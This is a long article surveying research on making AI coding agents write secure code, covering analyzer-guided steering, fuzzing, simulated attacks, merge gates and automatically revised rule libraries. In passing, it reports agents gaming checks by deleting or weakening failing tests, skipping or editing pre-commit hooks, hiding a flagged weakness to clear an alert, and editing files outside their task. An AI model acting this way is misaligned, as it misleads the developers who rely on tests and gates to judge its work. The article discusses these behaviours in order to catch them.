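| PromSec | 1.4 / 1.4 | 35.2 / 11.4 | 77.6 / 44.7 | 24.1 |
| Comment | 69.9 / 31.5 | 71.7 / 35.2 | 81.3 / 45.7 | 1.9 |
| Steering | 57.5 / 28.8 | 62.6 / 30.6 | 82.2 / 64.4 | 1.7 |

With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, three methods produced statistically significant gains in J: FDSP by 13.7 points, Steering by 11.9 and Self-Refine by 11.0. They differ by about two tasks out of 73, too few to rank them. Self-Refine, which uses no analyzer, did almost as well as the other two, so much of the gain doesn't depend on alerts.

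The three methods differ in how much working code they break. Per 100 tasks, Steering reduced the number of working but insecure programs from about 44 to 18. Of that drop of 26, roughly 12 correspond to the gain in secure programs and the other 14 to programs that stopped working. Self-Refine removed fewer insecure programs, about 18, but only seven programs stopped working.

Steering's clearest advantage is its low token use. DeepSeek wrote 1.7 times as many tokens with Steering as without guidance, compared with 9.8 times for FDSP and 18.3 times for Self-Refine. Across all models and benchmarks, Comment and Steering used 0.9 to 1.9 times the usual number of tokens, because an interruption discards only part of a program. But Steering doesn't necessarily save time. DeepSeek normally finished a RiskyPy program in two seconds, and running Semgrep after every line raised this to about 19 seconds,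 slightly longer than FDSP took.

Comment cost about the same as Steering but did much worse with DeepSeek, whose J dropped by 6.8 points, though not statistically significantly. Semgrep still flagged 72.6% of the finished programs under Comment, compared with 31.1% under Steering. One likely reason is that Comment passes on only the analyzer's warning, while Steering also recommends a repair. Recommending a repair seemed to matter for written rules too. Steering can also restart the whole program, which Comment can't, so the recommendation may not explain all of the difference.

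Neither Qwen model gained significantly from any method on any benchmark. With Steering, the judge rated more of their RiskyPy programs safe, but even more programs stopped working. PromSec did far worse, leaving the 14-billion-parameter model with working code on one task in 73. PromSec's release doesn't include its trained network, so Lunghi and colleagues trained their own. The original network might have done better.

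The study did not test a prompt that only reminds the model to write secure code, although such a reminder takes little effort to add and had helped GPT-5.6-Sol on other tasks. It is therefore unknown whether DeepSeek needed an analyzer or a five-round review to make these gains.

### When the analyzer has nothing to report

An analyzer can help only with weaknesses it detects. The next table covers DeepSeek's working programs, written without guidance.

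| Benchmark | Share of programs that were insecure (%) | Share of insecure programs with an alert (%) | Share of programs with an alert that were insecure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0 | 4.2 | 75.0 |
| BaxBench | 41.0 | 32.4 | 38.6 |
| RiskyPy | 45.5 | 93.8 | 47.6 |

On SecEvalPlus, alerts flagged at most 5.6% of the insecure working programs from each of the three models, so even perfect repairs to the flagged programs would have left more than 94% of the insecure ones unfixed.

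One SecEvalPlus task, for example, asks for a function that lists the files in a folder. The insecure version that Wang, Cao and colleagues provide pastes the folder's name into a shell command, which an analyzer might well flag. But the tests also require an error if the name is empty or the folder doesn't exist. Like the invoice function, a program that omits these checks has no suspicious line.

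Steering and Comment raised DeepSeek's J on SecEvalPlus by about three points, but the rise was not statistically significant. Semgrep flagged only 2.9% of DeepSeek's programs before any guidance, so its alerts are very unlikely to explain the whole rise.

On RiskyPy the analyzers caught almost every insecure program, but mainly because they flagged nine in ten of DeepSeek's working programs. A flagged program was barely more likely to be insecure than any other (47.6% against 45.5%). About half of the alerts therefore prompted the model to change code that the judge considered safe, and each such change could break the program.

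CodeQL, which follows data through a program, might raise fewer false alarms. Lunghi and colleagues ruled it out because it is too slow to run after every line. A team could still run it on finished code or before merging.

### The server that had to listen on 0.0.0.0

BaxBench gives an example of an alert that contradicts the task. A server set to the address 0.0.0.0 accepts network connections from anywhere, while one set to 127.0.0.1 accepts them only from the same machine. BaxBench runs each application inside a container, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate machine, and sends its test requests from outside, so the specification requires 0.0.0.0.

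Semgrep has a rule against exactly this setting. The rule makes sense for a developer trying out a half-finished application on a laptop in a café, where 0.0.0.0 would let strangers on the same network connect. On BaxBench it leads the model to make a change like this:

```python
app.run(host="0.0.0.0", port=5000)     # required by the task
app.run(host="127.0.0.1", port=5000)   # typical result of the alert
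```

The changed program starts normally and reports no error, but nobody outside the container can reach it. Lunghi and colleagues looked at 83 cases in which this alert had interrupted the model and the unguided version of the program had worked. In 79 of them, the models removed the required setting despite an instruction in the prompt to prioritize the task. The researchers call this overcompliance.

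Attacks also fail when a server can't be reached, so a lower attack rate doesn't always mean safer code. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that BaxBench could attack successfully fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but P also fell from 65.9% to 48.0% and J from 38.9% to 28.6%. FDSP with Bandit broke even more applications by rewriting the server's address, and left DeepSeek with working code on only 2.4% of the tasks.

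An agent that runs its own code might not notice the mistake, because every request would succeed if it tested the server from inside the same container. The problem would appear only when somebody tried to use the application from outside.

Models don't follow every mistaken alert. Another Semgrep rule flags programs that fetch a web address chosen while the program runs, which many RiskyPy tasks require. DeepSeek kept the flagged code in 53.4% of those cases. A conflict over a server's listening address may be easier to miss because the address is a small detail of the specification, whereas fetching an address is often the whole purpose of the task.

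Human developers usually ignore false alarms, which leaves the program intact, but a model that acts on one breaks the program. Since the instruction to put the task first failed 79 times out of 83, Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out such alerts before they reach the model. For a project that runs in containers, a team could switch off the rule on 0.0.0.0. Lunghi and colleagues also suggest requiring the model to either repair the code or contest the alert by citing the part of the specification that requires the flagged code. They haven't tested this, and it wouldn't help if the model overlooks the conflict between the alert and the specification.

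### Whether the model can make the repair

A correct alert is little use to a model that can't make the repair. Some repairs are easy, such as replacing the standard XML parser with a safer one, which may only require changing one import. Removing `eval`, a Python function that runs any text as code, can be much harder. A calculator that passes `2 + 3 * 4` to `eval` gets the right answer in one line, but a visitor can also type a command that deletes files. To replace `eval` here, the model has to write its own code to interpret arithmetic.

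Lunghi and colleagues recorded the outcome each time one of Semgrep's rules interrupted a program during Steering. "Solved" means that the alert disappeared and an insecure program became secure while still working. "Broken" means that a working program stopped working.

| What the alert was about | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, solved / broken | Qwen2.5-72B, solved / broken | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, solved / broken |
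|---|---|---|---|
| Standard XML parser | 0 / 2 of 33 | 9 / 6 of 99 | 30 / 2 of 99 |
| `eval` | 0 / 6 of 19 | 2 / 23 of 63 | 21 / 0 of 33 |
| Commands run through a shell | 0 / 5 of 18 | 1 / 3 of 48 | 4 / 5 of 45 |
| Loading data with pickle | 1 / 4 of 6 | 3 / 6 of 14 | 7 / 2 of 12 |

DeepSeek successfully removed `eval` in 21 of 33 cases and never broke a program. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in two cases and broke 23 programs. Qwen2.5-72B did better with the XML parser, where a local change is enough. Overall, it did little better than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so size alone doesn't seem to determine the results. The Qwen models also differ from DeepSeek in age and developer, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences.

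The counts of broken programs are probably too low, because the study classifies a case as "did nothing" if the unguided program was already secure, even if the guided version no longer works. That would explain why the rule on 0.0.0.0 has only 38 cases marked as broken, although the models removed the required setting in 79.

Lunghi and colleagues advise teams to pass on only alerts that have a local, unambiguous repair. The table supports this advice for weaker models, but for DeepSeek it would exclude the alert on `eval`, which produced the best results of all. Only 11 of the 225 rules interrupted a model, and only six did so ten times or more for any model, so there is little evidence for choosing among rules. Each team would have to test the rules it uses with its own model.

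### Why fewer alerts can be a misleading result

Many studies measure security by counting a static analyzer's alerts. If the same analyzer also guided the model, the evaluation is circular, because the model was working to remove the alerts that determine its score.

RiskyPy allows a direct comparison of the two ways of scoring. Four methods give the model an analyzer's alerts: Comment, Steering, FDSP with Bandit and a version of FDSP with Semgrep. Each was compared with unguided code on three models, for 12 comparisons in total. The share of programs that worked and raised no alert increased significantly in all 12, by 12.3 to 48.4 points. When the independent judge decided what was secure, J increased significantly in only two comparisons, FDSP and Steering, both with DeepSeek.

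With only 73 tasks, some real gains may have been too small to reach significance. But the small sample can't explain the results for the Qwen models, because none of their eight comparisons showed a gain of more than half a point in J, and six showed a loss.

Much of the gap comes from false alarms. Removing flagged code from a program that was already secure lowers its alert count without making it safer. Other programs lose their alert but keep a weakness. This happened in 8.6% to 12.1% of the RiskyPy cases in which an alert had interrupted Steering. Some of those programs may have had a second weakness that the analyzer didn't report, and in others the model may have hidden the original one. For example, if a rule looks only for queries joined with a plus sign, a model can clear the alert by joining the pieces another way, which leaves the username lookup open to attack.

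Scoring with a second analyzer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Semgrep and Bandit have similar rules for `eval`, pickle, shell commands and XML parsers, so code written to satisfy one often satisfies the other. The alert counts in Cisco's trial of Project CodeGuard avoid this problem because the agent never received an alert, but they still depend on the analyzers being right about each program.

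A company that judges its coding agent by the number of alerts could easily draw the wrong conclusion. With Steering, Qwen2.5-72B's share of working programs without alerts rose from 19.2% to 44.3%, but on the same tasks, its share of programs that worked and were secure fell from 34.7% to 30.6%.

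## Tests, simulated attacks and gates before code is accepted

Running a program on a hostile input shows whether that particular attack works, while a static analyzer predicts this from the program's text. Such tests can avoid many of the false alarms that lead models to damage correct code, but someone has to think of the input and decide what counts as a failure.

### Three ways to attack a draft

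A security test, such as the injection test for the username lookup, specifies the input and the expected result in advance. If the code fails and the expected result is right, the flaw is real, and the developer has an input that reproduces it. If the code passes, it withstands that one attack. Either a person who knows the weakness or a model can write the test.

Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs and checks for crashes. It needs no expected result, so it can expose mistakes that nobody anticipated. People or models supply a few starting inputs, and the fuzzer varies them. A string with a single apostrophe would break the vulnerable query and raise an error, so a fuzzer could well find that flaw. It would miss an open redirect, because a program that sends visitors to `//evil.com` runs without any error. The agent may also fix the crash without fixing the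 flaw. If it catches the database error and returns an empty result, the fuzzer no longer detects a crash, but the attack string `' OR '1'='1` forms a valid query and still returns every user.

The third method is to start the whole application, with its database and user accounts, and try to break in from outside. For example, a tester might log in as one customer and request another customer's invoice. A successful attack proves that the permission checks, framework and settings together let it through. It can also reveal a missing check, which an analyzer can miss because there is no suspicious line to flag. But the person or model writing the attack has to know that the invoice belongs to someone else. *SoK* (2026), a survey of secure code generation, recommends telling coding agents when an exploit test has broken their code so they can repair the flaw. It also warns that these tests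 are resource-intensive for whole applications and depend on the framework and earlier events in the session.

### AutoSafeCoder, an early combination

Nunez, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *AutoSafeCoder*, combined review and fuzzing in a system of three agents, all running GPT-4o:

1. The coding agent writes Python code from a description.
2. The static-analysis agent looks for weaknesses and returns their CWE numbers with suggested repairs. Despite its name, this agent is a model reading the code. The first two steps repeat for up to four rounds.
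3. The fuzzing agent proposes realistic inputs, and a program then alters them over 150 rounds, for example by raising a number or shuffling the characters of a string.
4. If an input crashes the code, the coding agent receives the input and the error, revises the code, and the fuzzer runs the same inputs again.

On 121 prompts from SecurityEval, Bandit flagged 59 of GPT-4o's programs (49%) and 44 of AutoSafeCoder's (36%). The fuzzer processed 65 programs and found crashes in only five, all of which the coding agent fixed. Missing packages and permission problems kept many of the others from running. On a separate set of general programming exercises, the share of working code fell from 90.9% to 87.8%. Because security and function were measured on different tasks, J is unknown.

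Wang, Cao and colleagues later tested AutoSafeCoder on 255 Python tasks that have both functional and security tests. With GPT-5, it produced working and secure code on 9.3% of the tasks, compared with 22.4% for a plain prompt. The share of tasks with working code, secure or not, barely changed (43.6% against 46.3%), so nearly all the loss was in security. The retest allowed only two repair rounds, but AutoSafeCoder's fuzzer may also have contributed to the loss. It detects crashes by the program's exit code, so it counts any uncaught Python error as a crash. The security tests, however, require the function to raise an error when it receives hostile input. The fuzzer may therefore have pushed GPT-5 to remove errors that the tests required.

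### Tests by the agent that wrote the code

An agent that tests its own username lookup will probably try "alice" and an unknown name, since those are the cases it had in mind. It may also mistake what the code does for what it should do. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) compared tests that models wrote from faulty code with tests they wrote from the corrected version. The models wrote many more tests that accepted the fault and rejected the correction when they worked from the faulty code. Only 2.98% of the tests they wrote from faulty code rejected the fault and accepted the correction. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), tests generated after faulty code caught 14% of the faults, significantly fewer than tests generated independently.

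That is a reason to write the tests before the code, or in a session without the code in its context, but neither guarantees good tests. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), models received inputs that triggered the faults and a description of the intended behaviour, yet their tests still caught at most about 30% of the faults.

*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) is more encouraging. Models given relevant context from the project wrote tests that caught 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while the existing human-written tests caught 17.2%. The comparison probably favours the models, since bugs often get into a project's history because the existing tests missed them. All four studies looked at bugs in general. Security flaws may be harder to test for because ordinary use doesn't reveal them.

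An agent told to make all tests pass can do so by changing the tests. OWASP lists the usual methods, including deleting a failing test, weakening its requirements, and replacing the component under test with a stand-in. It recommends automatic warnings when a change removes tests or any of their requirements, and says people should write the tests for logins, permissions, input validation and cryptography themselves.

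Imperfect tests can still help. In SecAwareCoder, a system by Wang, Cao and colleagues, a model lists the likely attacks on a task, writes code with those attacks in mind, and then writes functional and security tests from the same list. If the code fails these tests, the model revises it up to twice. The table shows the results with GPT-5 on the same 255 tasks.

| Method | P (%) | J (%) |
|---|---|---|
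| Plain prompt | 46.3 | 22.4 |
| SecAwareCoder without tests and revision | 40.4 | 16.9 |
| SecAwareCoder without the list of attacks | 51.8 | 25.8 |
| Full SecAwareCoder | 54.9 | 28.6 |

Listing the attacks without running any tests did worse than the plain prompt, much as naming CWE types in advance led to less working code on SusVibes. Adding tests and revision more than made up for the loss. But the code and the tests are based on the same list, so both are likely to miss any attack the list omits. Wang, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some generated tests pass when they shouldn't, and advise against treating code as proven secure because it passes every test.

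### When the tests come from someone else

Independent tests remove the shared blind spot but still cover only some attacks. Liang, Gan and colleagues measured this on 31 short Python tasks in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026). They divided the tests by type of behaviour or attack, showed the models one part and hid the other. They also started every repair method from the same first drafts, so that a lucky draft could not be mistaken for a good repair.

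Of 465 drafts, 252 failed a visible test and went back to the model. When the model received a short description of the failures, with security failures first, 80 drafts that had failed the hidden tests then passed them, and none that had passed then failed. With raw error logs, 83 drafts went from failing to passing and three from passing to failing, so the format of the message made little difference. No difference in the study was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, partly because there were so few tasks.

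Among programs that passed every visible test, between 5.6% and 18.8% failed a hidden one, depending on the method. One program that validated web addresses passed all the visible checks but accepted hostile addresses with encoded separators or a username before the domain. More rounds of repair would not have helped, because there was no failed check to prompt a fix.

Showing the tests to the model before it wrote anything raised J by 19.3 points on average across nine combinations of model and benchmark, but lowered it in two of them. A test can make a requirement clearer than prose does, but it can also draw the model's attention to the particular values in the test.

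### FALCON: judging what the program did

A model that writes a complete security test has to find an attack and also state the correct outcome. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, separated these jobs in a system called FALCON:

1. An attacker model reads the task and the changed code, and writes five to ten short scripts for each changed function. Each script calls the function with a hostile input. The model must not state what should happen or look at the project's tests.
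2. A program rejects scripts that fake an attack, for example by replacing the function with their own version or by reading a secret file themselves and printing it.
3. The remaining scripts run in an isolated environment, which records return values, errors, and attempted commands and network requests. A script that never reached the function counts for nothing.
4. Fixed rules inspect the record. The rule for SQL injection looks for the attack string inside the text of the query, with no parameter carrying it.
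5. A model judges the records that the rules can't decide. It sees the record and the task, but not the code.
6. If a record shows a violation, the coding agent receives the script, the record and the reason, and revises the code. The process allows at most five rounds.

Le and colleagues compared FALCON with three other kinds of feedback on the 119 small CWEval tasks, using GPT-5.4-mini and five rounds for each. They measured J with CWEval's own tests, which the model never saw.

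| Feedback | Rise in code the method itself judged secure (points) | Change in J (points) |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL alerts | 5.0 | +6.7 |
| A model's review of the source code | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Model-written tests with expected results | 11.8 | −1.7 |

With FALCON, J rose from 61.3% to 86.6%. Reports from the last two methods showed steady progress even though the code did not improve. Counting alerts can mislead in the same way.

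A separate accuracy test suggests why the reviews failed. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged half of the secure programs when it read their source code. When it read records of what the programs had done, it flagged 24%, while FALCON's fixed rules flagged 2%. The records came from CWEval's own test inputs, so the last two figures measure how well each method judges an attack, not how well FALCON finds one.

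Whether an attack is found depends on the attacker's skill and budget. GPT-5.4 broke 20% of the programs written by the same model when it could write only one script per task, and 40% when it could write 10 to 20. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B never broke more than 17%. Le and colleagues use "secure" to mean only that no accepted script exposed a violation within the budget.

FALCON achieved much less in real projects. On the 186 SusVibes tasks, the share of changes that met the benchmark's security criteria rose by 3.2 to 5.0 points with four models, averaged over SWE-agent, OpenCode and Claude Code. GPT-5.4 improved from 20.3% to 25.3%. The share of working code also rose slightly, so the security gain did not come from breaking programs. However, the gain amounts to only six to nine tasks, and the comparison did not include agents that were simply asked to check their work over the same number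 of extra rounds. The attacker also used the same model as the coding agent. Without information about a project's permission rules, that model can't detect that an attack has broken them.

### Gates between the agent and the finished product

FALCON can work as a gate, an automatic check outside the model that code must pass before anyone accepts it. Le and colleagues attached it to SWE-agent's command for submitting finished work. If FALCON finds a violation, it cancels the submission and returns the evidence to the agent.

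Most gates in current practice are simpler. *Balancing speed and safety*, published by Amazon Web Services (AWS), sorts them by when they act. Writing-time controls shape or check the code while the agent is working on it. Build-time controls examine the code after the agent submits it and before it reaches users. AWS also separates deterministic controls, which give the same result every time, from non-deterministic ones, which rely on a model's judgment, and treats human review as a third category.

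Rules files fall on both sides of the second division because the tool always loads them but the model may not follow them. AWS therefore recommends pairing each rules file with deterministic gates that can block a merge.

The first gate can be a pre-commit hook, a program that runs when someone tries to record a change and can block it. An agent with full access to the developer's computer may be able to skip or edit the hook, so the build should repeat the hook's checks.

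At build time, AWS first searches for passwords and access keys, because this uses few resources and catches a serious mistake. It then runs static analysis, followed by checks of the code's outside packages and of server settings. The package check matters especially for coding agents because models sometimes invent package names, and attackers register those names to publish malicious code. OWASP suggests blocking packages below a minimum age and treating those less than 30 days old with suspicion.

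A gate also needs a threshold for blocking code. AWS proposes blocking code with critical findings, asking for a written justification of serious ones and only tracking moderate ones. It warns that developers may bypass gates that cause too much friction, and analyzers flag sound code often enough to make that a real risk.

OWASP wants a person to review and approve every change before release, but AWS would let some low-risk changes through on automatic checks alone, because people who have to approve everything start approving by reflex. Neither gives measurements to support its position. The disagreement depends partly on whether a team can identify low-risk changes, which is difficult when agents edit files outside their task. OWASP says the most common failure in reviewing agents' work is missing these edits, and it recommends automatic warnings for unexpected changes to tests, package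 lists and build settings.

Some of these checks can run before the agent hands over its work. In Kiro, AWS's own coding tool, a team can attach hooks to events such as saving a file or finishing a task. One hook might scan for passwords, and another might ask the model to compare the code with the specification. Kiro can also generate property-based tests, which check a general requirement on hundreds of random inputs. For the username lookup, the requirement could be that every stored customer is found under their exact name, which would expose a filter that rejects O'Brien. The team has to set up the hooks and choose what they check, so code written in Kiro hasn't necessarily been scanned. A separate product, AWS Security Agent, can review pull requests against a team's security requirements, though that feature was still in preview when AWS described the framework.

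### One change from rule to merge

The stages are easiest to compare on a single change. Suppose a company asks an agent to build a page where support staff can look up a customer by username, and the project has all of these checks in place.

| Stage | A fault it can catch | How the fault could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Security rule, before the draft | A query with the username pasted into it | The agent never opens the rule |
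| Functional tests on the draft | A filter that refuses O'Brien | No test uses a name with an apostrophe |
| Search for secrets | A database password left in the code after a trial run | The password looks like ordinary text |
| Package check | A week-old package with a name that models tend to invent | The attacker registered it months ago |
| Simulated attack | A customer who can open the page and read Alice's record | The attacker doesn't know the page is for staff |
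| Tests after the revision | A new permission check that locks out support staff too | The team reruns only the attack that failed |
| Merge decision by a person | Home addresses on a page that doesn't need them | The reviewer approves out of habit |

The order of the checks matters most when the agent revises its code, because the functional tests and earlier scans have to run again afterwards. An agent that learns of the customer's successful attack might restrict the page to administrators. That would stop the attack but also block every legitimate search by support staff, and only a second run of the functional tests would reveal the problem. The revised code could also contain a new query or package that the earlier scans did not cover.

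### The case for control during generation

In *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, Benjamin Livshits argues that this whole approach leaves the most dangerous flaws in place. Serious vulnerabilities can often be triggered only by a rare chain of conditions, such as an error handler that runs only when the system is overloaded. A defender's automated attacks have a limited budget and must not disrupt working systems, while a real attacker can spend months on one target. Failure to find an exploit is therefore weak evidence that none exists, and code that withstands today's models may not withstand next year's. FALCON's results support the point about budgets, since each budget increase let GPT-5.4 break programs that had survived at smaller budgets.

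Livshits proposes hard limits on what a model can write. In constrained decoding, a program blocks any continuation that would break a given rule, such as a requirement to check the bounds of every array access or to escape all text that goes into a web page. Most models write from beginning to end, which makes some rules hard to check partway through. If the code so far reads a username but hasn't made it safe, the next line might still do so. Livshits therefore favours diffusion models, which produce a whole draft and refine it, so that a checker can examine the complete program. He expects most repairs to be local and points to a collection of past fixes that were mostly one or two lines long, but he reports no experiment with such a system.

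Someone also has to define "secure" precisely enough for a program to enforce it. Livshits raises this objection to a rival approach, formal verification, in which software proves that code matches a mathematical description. He describes a system, Astrogator, that confirmed 83% of correct programs and identified 92% of incorrect ones in a trial of 1,260 programs. The user must first check that the formal description matches what they want, and Livshits doubts that people who accept an agent's changes without reading them will do this carefully.

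The objection also applies to his own proposal. For SQL injection, one rule that keeps outside values out of the query text can serve almost every program. Escaping is harder to get right, as the Jinja case showed, because a constraint that covered only attribute values would have let the dangerous attribute names through. A hard ban on the address 0.0.0.0 would have made every BaxBench server unreachable, because the model could not have kept the setting the task required. No general constraint can determine which employees may see which customers. Someone at the company has to write those rules down, and turning them into a test would then take much less effort than developing a new way of generating code.

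Hard constraints look most promising for weaknesses that the same safe coding pattern prevents nearly everywhere. Teams can get part of the benefit without a new kind of model. They can give the agent a database function that accepts only fixed query text with separate parameters, and block any code change that accesses the database another way.

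## Rules revised from the agent's own failures

After an agent repairs code that a gate rejected, it starts the next session with no record of the repair unless the agent or a person wrote the lesson down. Guo and colleagues measured how often the same type of flaw then returns. They also built PRECEPT, a system that uses an agent's failures to revise its rule library.

### The same flaw in a new session

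The tasks came from SeCodePLT, a benchmark of short coding tasks with functional and security tests that *SECODEPLT* (2024) introduced. It contains several variants of each problem, and Guo and colleagues call the variants of one problem a task family. They built 14 sequences of tasks covering 12 CWE types. Each sequence began with a task on which Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all running Qwen3.6, had written working but insecure code. Each agent then went through three steps:

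1. It saw the failing security tests for its own code and tried to repair the code.
2. It worked on zero, three or six tasks about other weaknesses.
3. It attempted two more tasks with the original CWE type, one from the same family and one from a different family, five times each.

The agents repaired 36 of the 42 programs (85.7%). In a new session, 26.7% of their runs on the later tasks produced working code with the same type of weakness, compared with 27.5% of runs by agents that had never seen the first task.

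Those two figures could hardly have differed much, because the model hadn't changed and the repair could help in a new session only if the agent had saved something about it. The more informative result is that no agent saved anything about it, even though the tools' memory features were on.

The next table gives the share of runs that produced working code with the weakness when something did carry over to the later task. The ranges cover the three distances between the repair and that task.

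| What the agent had | Later task from the same family (%) | Later task from a different family (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier repair | 36.7 | 18.3 |
| New session after the repair | 30.6–35.8 | 17.8–21.7 |
| Same conversation as the repair | 13.9–17.1 | 20.0–25.1 |
| New session with the agent's own note | 13.9–15.6 | 13.9–16.7 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the agents fail to retain the lesson rather than lack the ability. This fits the results on variants of the same problem, where keeping the repair in the conversation cut the rate by about 20 points, even six tasks later. But on the other families, agents with the repair still in their context did no better than agents that had never made a repair, so remembering the repair perfectly would not have been enough.

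The notes had a similar limit. Guo and colleagues asked the agents to write down what they had learned, and the agents did so in 28 of 36 cases. Thirteen of those notes tied the lesson to the repaired task's own functions or fields. A note that a particular cache function must limit its entries is little help with an upload queue. On other families, the notes lowered the rate by 1.7 to 4.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance with 14 sequences.

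In a preliminary trial with 135 repairs, Guo and colleagues pasted the failed code and its repair into the next session's prompt. For variants of the same problem, this gave between a third and two thirds of the benefit of staying in the same conversation. For other problem families, it raised J, the rate of code that both works and is secure, by 9 to 10 points for Codex and Claude Code but lowered it by 9 points for Qwen Code.

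### What PRECEPT optimizes

PRECEPT leaves the model and the scaffold alone and revises only the rule library. The first version of the library contains published principles from OWASP and other sources, word for word. Let B be a version of the library, J(B) and P(B) the agent's rates with that version, and P(∅) its rate of working code with no library at all. PRECEPT looks for the library that

maximises J(B), subject to P(B) ≥ P(∅) − ε

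The goal is the highest rate of code that both works and is secure, as long as the rate of working code stays within ε of the agent's rate without help. Guo and colleagues set ε to three points because a one-line security reminder alone moves P by up to 1.8 points in either direction. If two libraries have the same J, the one that gives the agent less text to read is preferred.

The condition on P catches rules that break already insecure programs without changing J, as in the example of the 15 insecure programs that stopped working. The floor compares every version with the agent that has no library. If it compared each version with the previous one, ten revisions in a row could each lower the share of working code by one point and still pass.

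### One step of the loop

Guo and colleagues divided 818 Python tasks into 507 for training, 182 for validation and 129 for the final test, and kept each family within one group. Every step of the loop has four stages:

1. **Test.** The agent attempts all the training tasks with the current library. A program records which documents it opened, whether it opened them before its first edit, what it changed and which tests failed.
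2. **Analyse.** Separate instances of the same model look for the cause of each failure. They see the input that caused it and the expected result, but not the test's code.
3. **Draft.** They write a revision that covers a class of code, with a situation, a check and the behaviour that must stay allowed.
4. **Decide.** A program compares the old and revised libraries on new runs and accepts or rejects the revision.

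The analysing instances run on the coding agent's own model, so the lessons don't come from a stronger one. These instances can reject a revision that does well in the comparison, but they can't approve one that does badly.

The analysis sorts failures into four causes, and the cause determines which part of the library may change.

| Cause | What the records show | What the revision can change |
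|---|---|---|
| Rule missing | A security test fails and no rule covers the situation | Add a rule, or widen an existing rule's situation |
| Rule unread | The agent didn't open the document before its first edit | The index entry, or where the rule is kept |
| Rule misapplied | The agent read the rule, but a security test still fails | The check, or the situation |
| Rule too strict | A functional test fails on valid input | The allowed behaviour, or the situation |

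In the username lookup, any of the first three causes could lead the agent to paste the username into the query. If a security rule leads it to write a function that locks out a user named O'Brien, that failure has the fourth cause, and a stronger warning about SQL injection would make it worse.

Drafts of revised rules, like the agents' own notes, tend to reuse the names or details of a training task. PRECEPT sends back any draft that does this, and in the three main runs it flagged 147 of 338. Most of these were usable after rewriting, and only nine had to be dropped.

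A revision may change only the parts it specifies, through a fixed set of operations such as adding a rule, editing one field or moving a rule to another document. A model that rewrites a whole document can accidentally drop a security rule, and the omission is hard to notice. The fixed operations also leave a record, so a developer can trace each rule to its published source and see which step changed it.

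### Why a revision needs fresh runs

A useless revision can look like a success when it targets a task the agent has just failed. If the agent normally fails that task half the time, it still has a 50% chance of passing on the next attempt, and a pass would be mistaken for an improvement.

PRECEPT avoids this by rerunning the old library alongside the new one, four times each on every target task. Guo and colleagues measured the difference fresh runs make, using recorded runs and an earlier version of their acceptance test. A revision with no effect passed 68% of the time when they judged it on the runs that had selected its targets, and 12% of the time on fresh ones.

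The comparison counts a gain in security only on tasks where the code works with both libraries, so a revision gets no credit for breaking insecure programs. An improvement needs to exceed only half its standard error, so some useless revisions pass. The floor is also lenient, since the program rejects a library only when the runs clearly show that P is more than three points below the unaided agent's. In the main runs, the floor never stopped a revision that would otherwise have passed.

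Many improvements are too small to detect in one round, so PRECEPT keeps rejected revisions and their measurements in a ledger and can retry them. Of the 96 revisions it accepted in the three main runs, 29 needed more than one round.

Guo and colleagues follow one of these through Qwen Code's run. An earlier step had added a rule to join pieces of HTML with a space. Agents also put the space between list items, where it didn't belong, which made tasks in four families fail their tests. The loop classified the rule as too strict and drafted an exception for lists.

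In step 9, the exception was part of a package with a new rule on evaluating arithmetic safely. The new rule reduced J by 41.7 points on its own target tasks, and the whole package failed. In step 10, the exception gained an average of almost 50 points on its target tasks over two rounds, but those were only a few of the 507 tasks, and the overall effect was too small to pass. The exception passed in step 12, after a third round. Between steps 8 and 12, the unchanged library's score drifted from 70.0% to 68.5% by chance alone, so a single comparison can easily mislead.

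This rule has little to do with security. It describes the HTML format that SeCodePLT's tests accept, and the loop produced it because code in the wrong format counts as broken. A library can therefore raise J partly by encoding a benchmark's conventions, and those conventions may recur in test tasks that the same people wrote.

### Results on unfamiliar task families

Guo and colleagues ran each agent ten times on each of the 129 test tasks. The table includes ACE, SkillOpt and RuleEvolve, three other methods that learn from experience.

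| Guidance | Codex, P / J (%) | Claude Code, P / J (%) | Qwen Code, P / J (%) | J/P, range across agents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 / 41.7 | 46.3 / 36.9 | 45.0 / 36.9 | 79.7–81.9 |
| One-line reminder | 49.5 / 41.9 | 48.1 / 39.1 | 46.0 / 39.0 | 81.3–84.7 |
| Published principles | 50.7 / 42.5 | 48.9 / 41.5 | 47.6 / 40.7 | 83.8–85.5 |
| ACE | 44.2 / 37.5 | 42.1 / 36.9 | 40.3 / 35.0 | 84.9–87.7 |
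| SkillOpt | 49.3 / 38.8 | 45.1 / 37.6 | 42.9 / 35.3 | 78.8–83.3 |
| RuleEvolve | 51.8 / 43.7 | 46.4 / 39.1 | 45.8 / 38.1 | 83.1–84.4 |
| PRECEPT | 51.4 / 50.6 | 49.8 / 48.5 | 48.9 / 47.8 | 97.1–98.5 |

PRECEPT raised J by 8.9 to 11.6 points over the unaided agents, a statistically significant gain for all three. The published principles it started from gave no agent a significant gain. For Codex, working but insecure programs fell from about ten in every hundred runs to fewer than one, while P stayed the same, so the library made insecure programs secure without breaking them. For Claude Code and Qwen Code, about a third of the gain came from more programs working, and familiarity with the benchmark's conventions could have contributed to that part.

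Codex's gain was uneven across CWE types. Ten tasks about unlimited storage, where its J rose from zero to 68%, account for 5.3 of the 8.9 points. On another 20 tasks, about unsafe deserialization and incorrect authorization, Codex never produced working code with or without the library.

The statistical intervals are also probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the 129 tasks were independent. Many of the tasks are variants of the same problem, and a rule that solves one variant is likely to solve the others. The improvement is large enough that this doesn't put it in serious doubt, but its exact size is less certain than reported.

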